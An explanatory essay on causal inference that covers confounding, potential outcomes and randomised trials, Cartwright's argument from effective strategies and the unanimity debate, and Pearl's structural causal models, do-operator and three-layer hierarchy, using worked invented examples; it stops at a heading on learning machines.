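# Causal inference and the language of interventions: Pearl's causal hierarchy, Cartwright's critique, and the limits of learning from associations

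## Predicting an outcome and changing it

Causal inference is the study of how to find out what would happen if someone took an action, such as a doctor giving a drug or a government paying for a training course. It draws on statistics, computer science, economics and philosophy, and starts from the fact that a good prediction can be a poor guide to action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a mathematical language for questions about action. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has spent much of her career asking what the world has to be like for the answers to those questions to hold.

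The standard example is a barometer. When air pressure drops, the barometer's needle falls, and a storm often follows soon after. The needle is therefore useful for forecasting storms, but pushing it down won't cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes the example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who used it in 1969 with a column of mercury instead of a needle.

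### Seeing a value and setting it

Suppose the pressure drops on 200 of 1,000 days, and the needle falls on exactly those days. Storms follow on 120 of them and on 40 of the other 800.

The *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of B. The probability of a storm is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6 given a falling needle and 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05 given a steady one. Since these differ, there is an *association*, or statistical dependence, between needle and storm. The association has no direction, so each can be used to predict the other. The needle had fallen on three quarters of the stormy days and on fewer than a tenth of the calm ones.

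Suppose someone tosses a coin every morning and holds the needle down on heads and up on tails. The coin is unrelated to the weather, so pressure will be low on about a fifth of both heads days and tails days. The storm rate on both kinds of day is therefore about 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, the same as the rate over all 1,000 days, and the needle's position is no longer associated with storms.

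Air pressure produced the association between the needle and storms. It is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. Once the forecaster knows the pressure, the needle doesn't help predict a storm. If the needle sticks on a low-pressure day, the chance of a storm is still 0.6.

Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. The researchers repeat it over several years with large, representative samples and keep finding the same result. The association is real, but it arises because people with higher incomes and more education buy more books and also see the dentist more often. Giving people bookshelves would not improve their gums, and more data would not expose the mistake of expecting it to. In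 another of the article's examples, a dentist might reasonably use yellow fingertips to help predict gum disease, because smokers have them. Giving up smoking may lower the risk, but scrubbing the fingers will not.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside the system, as the coin-tosser does with the needle. Not every deliberate act is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks at the air pressure each morning and freely sets the needle to match. The needle still causes nothing, but it stays associated with the storm because the experimenter's choice depends on the air pressure, which causes storms.

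A second problem arises when an intervention affects the outcome without going through the variable it is meant to change. Suppose a doctor gives patients an inert drug, and they recover faster because receiving a pill raises their hopes. To rule out both problems, the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock put four conditions on an intervention. It must take complete control of the variable, must not affect the outcome by another route, must not be caused by something that affects the outcome by another route, and must leave the outcome's other causes as they were. All four conditions refer to causes, so nobody can use them to define causation in terms of something simpler, but experimenters can use them as a checklist.

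### Two outcomes for each person

The barometer needle is an easy case because everyone already knows how barometers work. Nobody knows beforehand what effect a drug or a school programme will have, so it helps to define precisely the effect one is looking for. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced a way to do this for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to studies without random assignment in 1974. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) recount this history in *Causal Inference*, which compares the field's main frameworks.

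The effect of a treatment on a person is the outcome that person would have with the treatment minus the outcome they would have without it. These are the person's two *potential outcomes*. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the example of a fourth-grader who might spend the year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. She has a potential test score for each programme, but she can take the test after only one of them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

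Holland argues that when we flick a switch and the light comes on, we infer the effect of the flick rather than observe it. We believe we know what the room would have been like without the flick only because we assume that rooms stay dark when left alone. If the light had been going on and off all evening for no apparent reason, we would be much less sure. With switches and laboratory equipment, we can often assume that the response does not depend on the time of the test and that an earlier test leaves no trace. The second assumption fails for a child who has just spent a year learning arithmetic, because what the child has learned would affect any later test.

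Holland also argued that something can count as a cause only if each person could have been exposed to it or not, because an effect is always relative to an alternative. On this view, schooling can be a cause of a test score, but a student's race or gender cannot. Bashir and colleagues are more lenient and accept that a question such as whether social position affects gum disease is causal in intent, though they concede that it is hard to say what experiment would answer it. Holland's rule seems too strict to cover everything people mean by "cause", but it is useful for someone making a decision because following it means specifying exactly what they would do and what the alternative is.

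If individual effects are out of reach, an average may not be. The *average treatment effect* is the mean outcome if all were treated minus the mean outcome if none were: for the arithmetic programme, the mean score if every child took the new one minus the mean if every child took the old one. Holland writes it as

E(Y<sub>t</sub>) − E(Y<sub>c</sub>),

where Y<sub>t</sub> and Y<sub>c</sub> are the outcomes under treatment and control and E stands for the mean over the whole population. The advantage of this quantity is that its two halves can come from different people. Some children can supply information about the first mean and other children about the second.

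The difficulty is that the children being compared may already differ. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training course that attracts people who are already better educated or more motivated, and who would do better in the job market even without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 800 people could take such a course, enrolment is voluntary, and the course would raise each person's weekly pay by exactly $20.

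| | People | Pay without the course | Pay with the course | Number who enrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More motivated | 400 | $500 | $520 | 300 |
| Less motivated | 400 | $400 | $420 | 100 |

Those who enrol earn $495 on average afterwards, and those who don't earn $425. The difference is $70, more than three times the true effect of $20. The other $50 would have existed without the course, because the people who enrolled would still have averaged $475 and the others $425. Holland shows that when a treatment has the same effect on everyone, the observed difference between the groups equals the average treatment effect plus the difference there would have been without the treatment.

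### Why a coin toss helps

A *randomised trial* assigns treatment by chance. If the organisers of the course toss a coin for each of the 800 people, each group will get about half of the motivated people and about half of the rest. The trained group then earns about $470 and the untrained group about $450, a difference close to the true effect of $20.

The organisers can observe mean pay with the course only among those who took it, but they want the mean for all 800 people. The two generally differ, because the people who took the course may be unusual. But when a coin toss decides who takes the course, the result is independent of everything about a person that came before it, including the two potential outcomes. Apart from luck, the people who took the course are then representative of the 800, so their mean pay estimates what the mean would be if everyone took it. In the same way, the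 mean pay of those who did not take the course estimates what the mean would be if no one took it. The difference between the two means therefore estimates the average treatment effect, whereas before randomisation it gave only an association.

The organisers did not have to measure motivation, or even think of it, for this to work. This is the main advantage of randomised trials. In a study without random assignment, researchers can compare like with like only on the characteristics they know about and have recorded, whereas a coin toss is also independent of the unrecorded ones.

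However, as Bashir and colleagues point out, randomisation makes the groups comparable only on average. In any single trial, chance may still put more of the motivated people in one group. Such imbalances become less likely and less serious as the trial grows.

Assigning the pill by coin flip also fixes only one of the two failures described above. It guarantees that who gets the pill does not depend on who was going to recover, but it does not remove the effect of the hope that the pill inspires, which is why drug trials commonly give the control group a dummy pill. People also do not always follow their assignment. Researchers therefore usually compare the groups as originally assigned, including the people who dropped the treatment, since regrouping people by what they actually did would reintroduce the confounders. The trial then estimates the effect of *offering* the treatment, which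 may be smaller than the effect of taking it but could well be more useful to a government that can only offer training.

An accurate average effect can still mislead about an individual. Holland contrasts a state education director, who has to choose one reading programme for every first-grader and so rightly wants the average, with someone who cares about one particular child. If a programme raised half the children's scores by ten points and lowered the other half's by ten, its average treatment effect would be zero, even though it affected every child. Researchers can partly check for this by estimating the effect separately in different subgroups. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the effect varies between people, but similar estimates don't rule out variation within the subgroups.

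Researchers often cannot run a trial, either because it would be unethical, as with assigning people to smoke for thirty years, or because it is impossible, as with assigning them a childhood. Much of what people want to know about causes therefore has to come from data collected outside experiments.

### Pearl and Cartwright

Judea Pearl, born in Tel Aviv in 1936, came to causation from engineering. His *Biographical Sketch* lists degrees in electrical engineering and physics, industrial work on electronic memory, and a move to the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1970. He won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, in 2011 for work including "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning", according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Judea Pearl*. He asked how to express a causal question mathematically, and how to tell whether the available data and stated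 assumptions are enough to answer it. Ordinary probability notation has a symbol for observing that the needle is low but none for pushing it there, so Pearl added one, the do-operator. He also sorted questions into three layers: association, intervention and counterfactual.

Nancy Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) separated laws about what goes with what from laws about what makes things happen. One example was an insurer whose customers lived longer than average, although buying its policy would not have lengthened anyone's life. Cartwright had written her doctoral thesis on quantum mechanics. In an interview for the BBVA Foundation's *The Frontiers of Knowledge Award goes to Nancy Cartwright* (2026), she recalled her surprise that lasers, which are based on quantum theory, came out of the engineering department. The people who built them soon stopped using the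 theory and relied on classical physics, know-how and a knowledge of materials. From the 1990s she took a similar concern to social policy, asking what has to be true for a causal claim to hold and what more has to be true before anyone can use it.

Pearl and Cartwright agree that associations alone do not settle what to do. They differ over how much of the other information needed a formal model can supply. Both views bear on when something learned from associations can support a decision to act. The training course shows why the records alone are not enough. Suppose nobody wrote down who was motivated, so the files contain only enrolment and pay. The same files could have come from a town where people enrolled by lottery and the course raised average pay by $70. An official who has only the files cannot tell which town she is in, and a course that costs $40 a week per person is worth its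 price in only one of them.

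## Cartwright's argument from effective strategies

Bertrand Russell argued in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912–13) that science contains only *laws of association*, which describe how often two qualities or quantities occur together, and that nobody can derive causal principles from them. Many later philosophers followed David Hume in treating causation as a kind of regular co-occurrence. In 1979, Cartwright agreed with Russell that causal principles can't be derived from laws of association, but denied that science contains only such laws. *Causation in a Physical World*, an overview of the subject, dates the modern debate in the philosophy of science to that reply.

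A law of association describes what occurs together, either always or with some probability. For example, a force f on a particle of mass m always occurs with an acceleration of f/m. Such a law does not specify what causes what. A *causal law* does, such as the law that aspirin relieves headaches, which can be true in general even though some aspirins fail. Cartwright argued that we need causal laws to explain why some plans work and others do not.

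### The insurance letter and the swamps

Cartwright's argument starts from a letter she received from TIAA, an insurer of college teachers whose customers lived longer than average. TIAA wrote that it "simply wouldn't be true" to say that buying a policy would make her live longer. In her other example, French canal builders found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading, but burying contaminated blankets did not.

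Cartwright's first premise is that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is a matter of fact. An *effective strategy* is an action that brings about its goal rather than merely being associated with it. Oiling the swamps was effective regardless of what the builders believed about malaria, how much they wanted to be rid of it, or what the oil cost. TIAA might have been wrong about its policies, but it would then have been wrong about a matter of fact.

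The second premise is that we can't use associations to distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones. Long life is more probable among TIAA's policyholders, so someone who chose whatever is associated with the goal would buy the policy. The obvious solution is to compare similar people. Cartwright returned to the case thirty years later in *How To Do Things With Causes* (2009), explaining that professors tend to have healthy habits and good basic health. Among people who are alike in both, being a professor is no longer associated with living longer. The rest of the argument concerns which similarities to look for and whether we can learn this from associations.

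### Smokers who exercise

Leaving out a relevant factor can reverse the conclusion. Cartwright imagines that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise is even more effective at preventing it, and that smokers exercise much more than non-smokers. Her example has no figures, so the ones below are invented.

| | Smokers | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
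| Exercise | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Do not exercise | 100 | 40 (40%) | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 1,000 | 275 (27.5%) |

Smokers have more heart disease than non-smokers, both among people who exercise and among people who don't. Yet smokers as a whole have less than half the rate of non-smokers, because most smokers exercise and most non-smokers never do. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in a whole population can disappear or reverse in every one of its parts.

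A cause can also lower the probability of its effect when it is correlated with the absence of a stronger cause. Cartwright takes an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which someone picks one of two radioactive materials at random and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. The probability of a large number of clicks is 0.9 with polonium and 0.1 with uranium, so it is 0.5 before anyone knows which material was picked. Learning that it is uranium lowers the probability of many clicks, but if many clicks then occur, the uranium still caused them.

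### Condition CC

From cases like these Cartwright drew a rule, which she labelled CC. A factor C causes an effect E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that is alike in all the other causes of E:

P(E | C & K<sub>j</sub>) > P(E | K<sub>j</sub>) for every K<sub>j</sub>.

Each K<sub>j</sub> is one complete arrangement of the other factors that cause or prevent E. If exercise is the only other factor, there are two arrangements, and smoking meets the condition in both. Among exercisers, the rate of heart disease is 10% for smokers and 9.5% overall. Among non-exercisers, it is 40% for smokers and 31% overall. With n other yes-or-no factors, there are 2<sup>n</sup> arrangements to check.

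The list must leave out anything that C causes. If smoking damaged the heart only by raising blood pressure, comparing smokers with non-smokers of the same blood pressure would hide the damage. Cartwright conceded that her wording of this exclusion was too strong, because it also drops factors that C *can* cause even when something else caused them. She could find no better version that didn't rely on facts about what caused what in individual cases.

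CC is circular as a definition of "cause", since specifying the K<sub>j</sub> requires knowing the other causes of E. Cartwright admitted this and did not offer CC as a definition. She claimed that it limits which causal laws are compatible with which associations. Occasionally only one set of causal laws fits, but in general several do, so two worlds could share all their laws of association and still differ in their causal laws. The two towns with identical training-course files were a milder case, because a record of who was motivated would have distinguished them, whereas no further record of associations would distinguish Cartwright's two worlds. Cartwright asserted this without a general proof; the later causal hierarchy theorem makes a related claim precise.

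### Why roller skating is no defence

Cartwright argues that holding everything fixed, causes and non-causes alike, is not a good way out of the circle, because too fine a division misleads as badly as too coarse a one. The graduate school at Berkeley was accused of discriminating against women because it rejected them at a higher rate than men. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the 85 departments one by one and found that most admitted women at about the same rate as men, and some at a higher rate. Women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants.

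People accept this as at least some defence of the university. They would not accept it if sorting the applicants by roller-skating ability had made the difference vanish, although the arithmetic could be exactly the same. This is because applying to an oversubscribed department helps cause a rejection and skating doesn't, which we judge from what we already believe about causes.

The Berkeley case is more complicated than Cartwright's use of it suggests. If being a woman affected which department a person applied to, then the choice of department was an effect of the factor under investigation, and under her own rule we should not hold it fixed. Holding it fixed would answer a narrower question, about how departments treated the women who applied to them. But this complication supports her main point, because deciding which comparison to make requires another causal fact.

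A critic could object that the skating pattern would be an accident of limited data, and that in the "true" probabilities irrelevant factors would make no difference once all the causes were fixed. Cartwright replied that such correlations can be stable over time and across random samples, and can pass any statistical test we are willing to demand. Anyone who dismisses them as false needs some basis for doing so to replace the list of causes.

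Cartwright argues that whether a strategy is effective is a matter of fact. The answer depends on which factors one holds fixed, and only the causal laws determine which factors are the right ones. She concludes that causal laws must be objective too.

### No causes in, no causes out

In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, Cartwright (1989) gave the negative half of this argument its slogan, "no causes in, no causes out", which means that an argument with a causal conclusion needs at least one causal premise. The book then grounds general causal claims in *capacities*, the stable powers of things to produce effects, but the slogan does not depend on capacities.

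We can still learn new causal facts from frequencies by combining them with causal knowledge we already have, though neither is enough alone. Someone who knows that exercise protects the heart, and that nothing else confounds the comparison, can learn from the table that smoking harms the heart. A randomised trial requires much less prior causal knowledge, but its organisers still have to assume that the coin toss affects people's pay only by determining who takes the course.

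Pearl holds the same view. On his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he considered in 2018 whether a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly cause which, can single out the variables that have no effect on an outcome. He answered that no method could do so without further assumptions, and credited Cartwright with the slogan. He added that this was true whether the question was about the size of an effect or only its existence. Pearl and Cartwright later disagreed about how to state the causal premises and how often they are true.

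### Scoring acts by conditional probability

Decision theory ranks acts by combining how desirable their possible results are with how likely each act is to lead to them. Standard versions in the 1970s measured that likelihood by the conditional probability of the result given the act. Cartwright pointed out that this makes effectiveness depend on association alone, so buying the TIAA policy counts as a way to live longer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already objected that a spurious correlation is no reason to act. They proposed using the probability of a counterfactual instead, in this case the probability that one *would* live long if one *were* to buy the policy. Cartwright thought the proposal apt but premature, since philosophers had only the beginnings of an account of such probabilities and no method for measuring them.

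Her alternative uses probabilities of ordinary events. A strategy S is effective for a goal G in a given situation if and only if

Σ<sub>j</sub> P(G | S & K<sub>j</sub>) P(K<sub>j</sub>) > Σ<sub>j</sub> P(G | K<sub>j</sub>) P(K<sub>j</sub>),

where the sum runs over every arrangement of the other causes of G that the situation leaves open. The important part is the weight P(K<sub>j</sub>), which is how common the arrangement is among everyone, not how common it is among people who do S.

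Suppose someone from the invented population is deciding whether to smoke and does not know whether she will take up exercise. Half of the 2,000 people exercise, so the left-hand side for heart disease is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%, and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 9.5% + 0.5 × 31% = 20.25%. Because the left-hand side is larger, smoking is an effective way to get heart disease. The same weighting gives 17.5% for not smoking. The plain conditional probabilities are 13% for smokers and 27.5% for non-smokers, which would have made smoking seem to lower her risk.

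If S is not correlated with the other causes of G, the formula reduces to the conditional probability, which is why the simple comparison is good enough in a randomised trial. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reached a formula with the same structure while working on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a player's choice is excellent evidence about how much money is already in a box but cannot change the amount.

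Defenders of conditional probability can reply that a professor considering TIAA already knows she is a professor, and that given this, the policy may be no further evidence about how long she will live. This reply works for people who know the relevant facts about themselves, but it doesn't work for the undecided smoker. Taking up cigarettes would be good evidence that she is going to exercise, but advising her to do so would still be bad advice.

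### Must a cause work in every situation?

CC requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in *every* causally uniform situation, which philosophers came to call *contextual unanimity*. Cartwright defended this requirement by arguing that if a cause fails to raise the probability in some situation, there must be a reason. For example, swallowing an acid poison may kill, and so may swallowing an alkali poison, but swallowing both may do nothing. She treated this as three separate causal truths, about acid without alkali, alkali without acid, and the two together.

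Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, described a more awkward case, in which smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by twelve on average but protects a few people because of their constitution. Unanimity then makes it false that smoking causes lung cancer. Since nobody could rule out such a minority, nobody would have good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco industry's defenders would be vindicated. Dupré proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect in a *fair sample*, one in which the other causes are as common as in the population.

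Ellery Eells defended the unanimity theory against Dupré in his 1987 paper *Probabilistic Causality*. He had earlier worked within the theory with Elliott Sober in *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity* (1983). Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". In his view, smoking would be a cause of cancer among people without the protective constitution, a preventive among those with it, and "mixed" in the population as a whole.

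Dupré answered that on this view we would hardly ever know which population our causal claims were about. Thirty-one relevant factors would make over two billion combinations, a number he compared with the size of the human race, so many groups would be empty and the typical one would contain about one person. A controlled experiment measures only an average, so requiring unanimity would make it nearly worthless as evidence of causes. Cartwright moved in his direction, and in 1988 she and Dupré published a paper on causes that might have opposite effects even in a perfectly uniform population.

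The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* regards this as a disagreement about the word "cause", because both sides agree on which factors are relevant to cancer. Weinberger (2025), in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, traces it to a confusion between confounding and real variation in an effect from person to person. If exercise cuts the risk of heart disease by 0.2 for the quarter of people with a family history of it and by 0.1 for everyone else, it cuts the risk by 0.125 on average. A researcher can estimate that average without recording family history, as long as nothing confounds the comparison. Cartwright therefore asks for too much when she requires *all* the other causes to be held fixed.

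Dupré's objection counts against CC but does not defeat the argument from strategies. His condition is a weighted average over the same kind of background situations, much like Cartwright's formula for strategies, and someone still has to specify which situations to average over. To build a fair sample from people who already smoke, a researcher must match them on the other known causes of cancer. Weinberger's version requires fewer causal facts than Cartwright's, but it still requires some.

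### The Humean reply

Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, challenges the last step, from the usefulness of causal laws to their being basic features of the world. He argues that Cartwright's later idea of a *nomological machine* fits real examples of effective strategies better than CC and the framework of causal laws do. A nomological machine is an arrangement of parts stable enough to produce regular behaviour, such as a toaster, in which pushing down the lever is regularly followed by toast. If such arrangements explain why some strategies work, Hoefer says, we don't need to add causal laws here. He notes that this largely agrees with what Cartwright had come to think by then.

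A Humean can take this line and still agree that the association between policies and long lives is no guide to action. Humeans hold that causal facts come from the whole pattern of what happens in the world, which is far richer than any table of frequencies. Hoefer's reply therefore weakens the case for causal laws over and above that pattern, but it does not change the advice to the insurance buyer. A strict Humean must also explain what the parts of these machines do without appealing to the powers Cartwright says they have. Weinberger says that whether causes can be reduced to probabilities is less settled than philosophers commonly presume, and cites an attempt by Wolfgang Spohn. Papineau (2025) instead offers a theory of what causation must be like for researchers to succeed in inferring it from probabilities.

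In 2009 Cartwright called her 1979 argument "badly flawed", although she still held its conclusion that associations alone do not separate good strategies from bad ones. She had assumed that a formula for testing whether A causes a result also predicts what will happen when someone sets about doing A. The formula predicts this only if the action leaves the other causes and the causal laws unchanged.

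Her counterexample was her husband, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who was about to retire from Oxford and had an offer from Stanford. He told her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance, and she thought he was right. He would get the insurance by becoming a professor in California, away from the damp air of the Thames Valley, and the association with long life would hold for someone who got the policy that way.

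## Structural causal models and the three layers

As Hampshire's case illustrates, we can't predict the result of an action without knowing what it changes and what it leaves alone. Pearl represents this with a *structural causal model*, which has one equation for each variable. Each equation specifies how other variables and unobserved background factors produce that variable. To represent an action, we replace the equation for the variable acted on and keep the others.

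### Equations that run one way

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as having four parts. The *background variables*, U, get their values from outside the model. The *modelled variables*, V, get theirs from a set of functions, F, one for each variable:

v<sub>i</sub> ← f<sub>i</sub>(pa<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>).

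Here pa<sub>i</sub> stands for the values of the variable's *parents*, the other modelled variables that directly affect it, and u<sub>i</sub> stands for the values of the background variables that directly affect it. The fourth part assigns a probability P(u) to each combination of background values, which are the only source of chance in the model. Once we fix u, the functions determine the values of all the modelled variables, as long as no variable affects itself through a loop.

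The arrow in the formula matters because an ordinary equation has no direction. Pearl's *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (2010) credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with the first attempt to deal with this, in 1921. Wright would write the severity of a symptom as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease and u is everything else that affects the symptom. Anyone can rearrange this as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom produces the disease. Wright therefore added a diagram with an arrow from the disease to the symptom. Leaving out an arrow from the symptom to the disease is also a claim, that relieving the symptom won't cure the disease.

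Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example with two dice. The numbers on the dice, U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub>, are the background variables, and the modelled variables are their sum and difference:

X ← U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub>

Y ← U<sub>1</sub> − U<sub>2</sub>

The difference is zero in 6 of the 36 equally likely rolls, so P(Y = 0) = 1/6. If we learn that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. But suppose the person who reports the sum always reports 2, whatever the dice show. The first equation becomes X ← 2 and the second stays the same, so the difference is still zero with probability 1/6.

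*Surgery* replaces one equation in a model with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. This defines the *do-operator*, where P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y after surgery sets X to x. In the dice game, P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6. The operation is always well defined within a model, but Cartwright disputes whether real systems allow one mechanism to be replaced without disturbing the others.

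To calculate either kind of probability, we go through every combination of background values, work out Y for each, and add up the probabilities of those that give the result we want:

P(y) = the sum of P(u) over every u for which Y(u) = y

P(y | do(x)) = the sum of P(u) over every u for which Y<sub>x</sub>(u) = y

Y(u) is the value of Y under the original equations, and Y<sub>x</sub>(u) is its value after surgery has set X to x. The second is called a potential outcome. Neyman and Rubin took potential outcomes as their starting point, whereas Pearl derives them from the equations.

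### A drug that seems to save lives

Bareinboim and colleagues also invent a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. The modelled variables are hypertension (Z), taking a drug (X) and survival (Y), each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equations are:

Z ← 1 if U<sub>r</sub> = 1 and U<sub>z</sub> = 1; otherwise 0

X ← 1 if Z = 1 and U<sub>x</sub> = 1, or if Z = 0 and U<sub>x</sub> = 0; otherwise 0

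Y ← 1 if X = 1 and U<sub>r</sub> = 1, or if X = 0 and U<sub>r</sub> = U<sub>y</sub>; otherwise 0

U<sub>r</sub> is resistance, and the other three background variables stand for whatever else affects hypertension, prescribing and survival. All four are independent, and the probability of equalling 1 is 0.25 for U<sub>r</sub>, 0.95 for U<sub>z</sub>, 0.9 for U<sub>x</sub> and 0.7 for U<sub>y</sub>.

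Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and 95% of them do. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without it. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who takes it. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the rest survive. Among 10,000 patients, the model gives these numbers on average:

| | Treated | Treated who survive | Untreated | Untreated who survive |
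|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 | 2,150 (100%) | 350 | 245 (70%) |
| Not resistant | 750 | 0 (0%) | 6,750 | 2,025 (30%) |
| Everyone | 2,900 | 2,150 (74.1%) | 7,100 | 2,270 (32.0%) |

At layer 1, we ask what we can infer about one variable from observing another. The bottom row shows that the probability of survival is 0.741 among patients who took the drug and 0.320 among those who didn't. A hospital that recorded only treatment and survival would see that patients on the drug were more than twice as likely to live.

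At layer 2, we can ask what would happen if a health official gave the drug to everyone. Surgery replaces the second equation with X ← 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Only the resistant patients survive, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official withheld the drug from everyone (X ← 0), survival would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The average treatment effect is −0.15, which means that treating everyone instead of no one would lead to 15 more deaths per 100 patients.

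The association and the effect have opposite signs because of how doctors choose whom to treat. They can't see resistance, but they can see hypertension, which only resistant patients have, so 74% of treated patients are resistant, against 5% of untreated ones. Most of the treated patients would have had a good chance of survival without the drug. The drug raises a resistant patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and lowers anyone else's by 30. Non-resistant patients are three times as numerous, so the drug lowers survival on average.

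More patients survive under the doctors' existing practice (4,420 of 10,000, or 44.2%) than would survive if the official banned the drug or if everyone received it. The doctors could do better still by giving the drug to every patient with hypertension and to nobody else, in which case about 47% would survive. Layer 2 also covers rules like this, in which the action depends on something the doctor observes. Patients with hypertension are all resistant, so the drug raises their chance of survival from 70% to 100%. For other patients, it lowers the chance from about 31% to under 2%.

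All these answers come from the equations, which nobody knows for a real disease. Bareinboim and colleagues consider it "essentially hopeless" to specify a full model in many practical settings. Researchers may still know which variables affect which, and in this example a causal diagram of that knowledge, together with records that include hypertension, would be enough to recover 0.25 and 0.40.

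### Asking about patients who have already died

In the invented population, 4,830 patients die without taking the drug. Whether it would have saved them is a layer 3 question. Such questions are about a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same case had something been different, given what did happen. The layer 2 answer, that 25% of patients survive if everyone takes the drug, is wrong for this group because they went untreated and died, which is evidence about their resistance.

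Pearl's method has three steps, which he calls *abduction*, *action* and *prediction*. Abduction uses what happened to update the probabilities of the background values. Of the 4,830 patients who died without the drug, 105 were resistant and 4,725 were not, so the probability of resistance falls from 25% to about 2.2%. The action step replaces the equation for X with X ← 1. Prediction then runs the altered model with the updated probabilities. Since only resistant patients survive the drug, about 2.2% of those who died would have lived if they had taken it.

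In symbols, the question is P(Y<sub>X=1</sub> = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). It involves two versions of the model: the original, in which the patient went untreated and died, and an altered one, in which the same patient takes the drug. The general rule for layer 3 is to run every version in the question on each background state, then add up the probabilities of the states that give the specified result in all of them. At layer 2, each probability involves only one version.

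Of the 2,270 patients who survived without the drug, only the 245 resistant ones, about 11%, would have survived with it. The doctors were therefore mostly right to withhold it from both groups.

Pearl's undated note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates the practical use of counterfactuals with civil courts, which ask whether an injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's actions. Suppose one of the treated patients dies, and the family sues the doctor. All resistant patients survive the drug, so this patient can't have been resistant and would have had a 30% chance of surviving without it. The claim would fail the court's test, even though the drug took away that chance.

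No trial could check these answers directly, because they depend on both potential outcomes of the same patient. The statistician Philip Dawid objected to such counterfactuals in 2000. His objection applies to layer 3 but not to layer 2, where a trial can measure both averages.

### Where surgery came from

Economists were changing equations to represent policies long before Pearl. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the idea to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo, which considered two quantities that affect each other:

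y = ax + ε<sub>1</sub>

x = by + ε<sub>2</sub>

The terms ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub> stand for other influences. Haavelmo showed that ax is not the average value of y among cases where x has a given value. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and the other influences are independent and vary equally. In the records, y is then 0.8 higher on average for each extra unit of x, because some of the association comes from the effect of y on x. Haavelmo explained what a means by turning from passive prediction to government planning. If a government sets x itself, the second equation no longer applies, and each extra unit of x adds only 0.5 to y.

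Haavelmo then imagined a government that uses taxes and public spending to hold national income at a fixed level. He kept the equations for consumption and private investment and changed only the one for income, adding government expenditure that adjusts to offset whatever consumers and investors do. In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Strotz and Wold (1960) tried to define what it means for a parameter in a system of linear equations to have a causal interpretation. They simplified Haavelmo's adjustment to "wiping out" the whole equation.

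The link to diagrams came later, at a 1991 congress in Uppsala, where the philosopher Peter Spirtes showed a slide of how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. The arrows into the variable disappear, because its usual causes no longer affect it, but the arrows out of it remain. In the drug example, manipulating treatment removes the arrow from hypertension to treatment and keeps the one from treatment to survival. Pearl later wrote that this slide, together with deterministic equations, was "the key" to his account of manipulation. In a 1995 paper he wrote the operation as either *set* or *do*, and *do* became the standard notation.

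Haavelmo thought his procedure was "only natural", but Pearl calls it revolutionary because the procedure itself, rather than a coefficient, defines an effect. It therefore works for equations of any form, including the if-then rules of the drug example, which have no single coefficient for the drug's effect.

A 1992 dispute shows why a separate notation was useful. The economist Arthur Goldberger said that ax was the expected value of y if x were *fixed*. The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it could not be, because it was not the expected value of y *given* x. Pearl thinks both were right, since Goldberger was talking about P(y | do(x)) and Wermuth about P(y | x), and standard notation could express only the second.

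### Pearl's claim about learning machines

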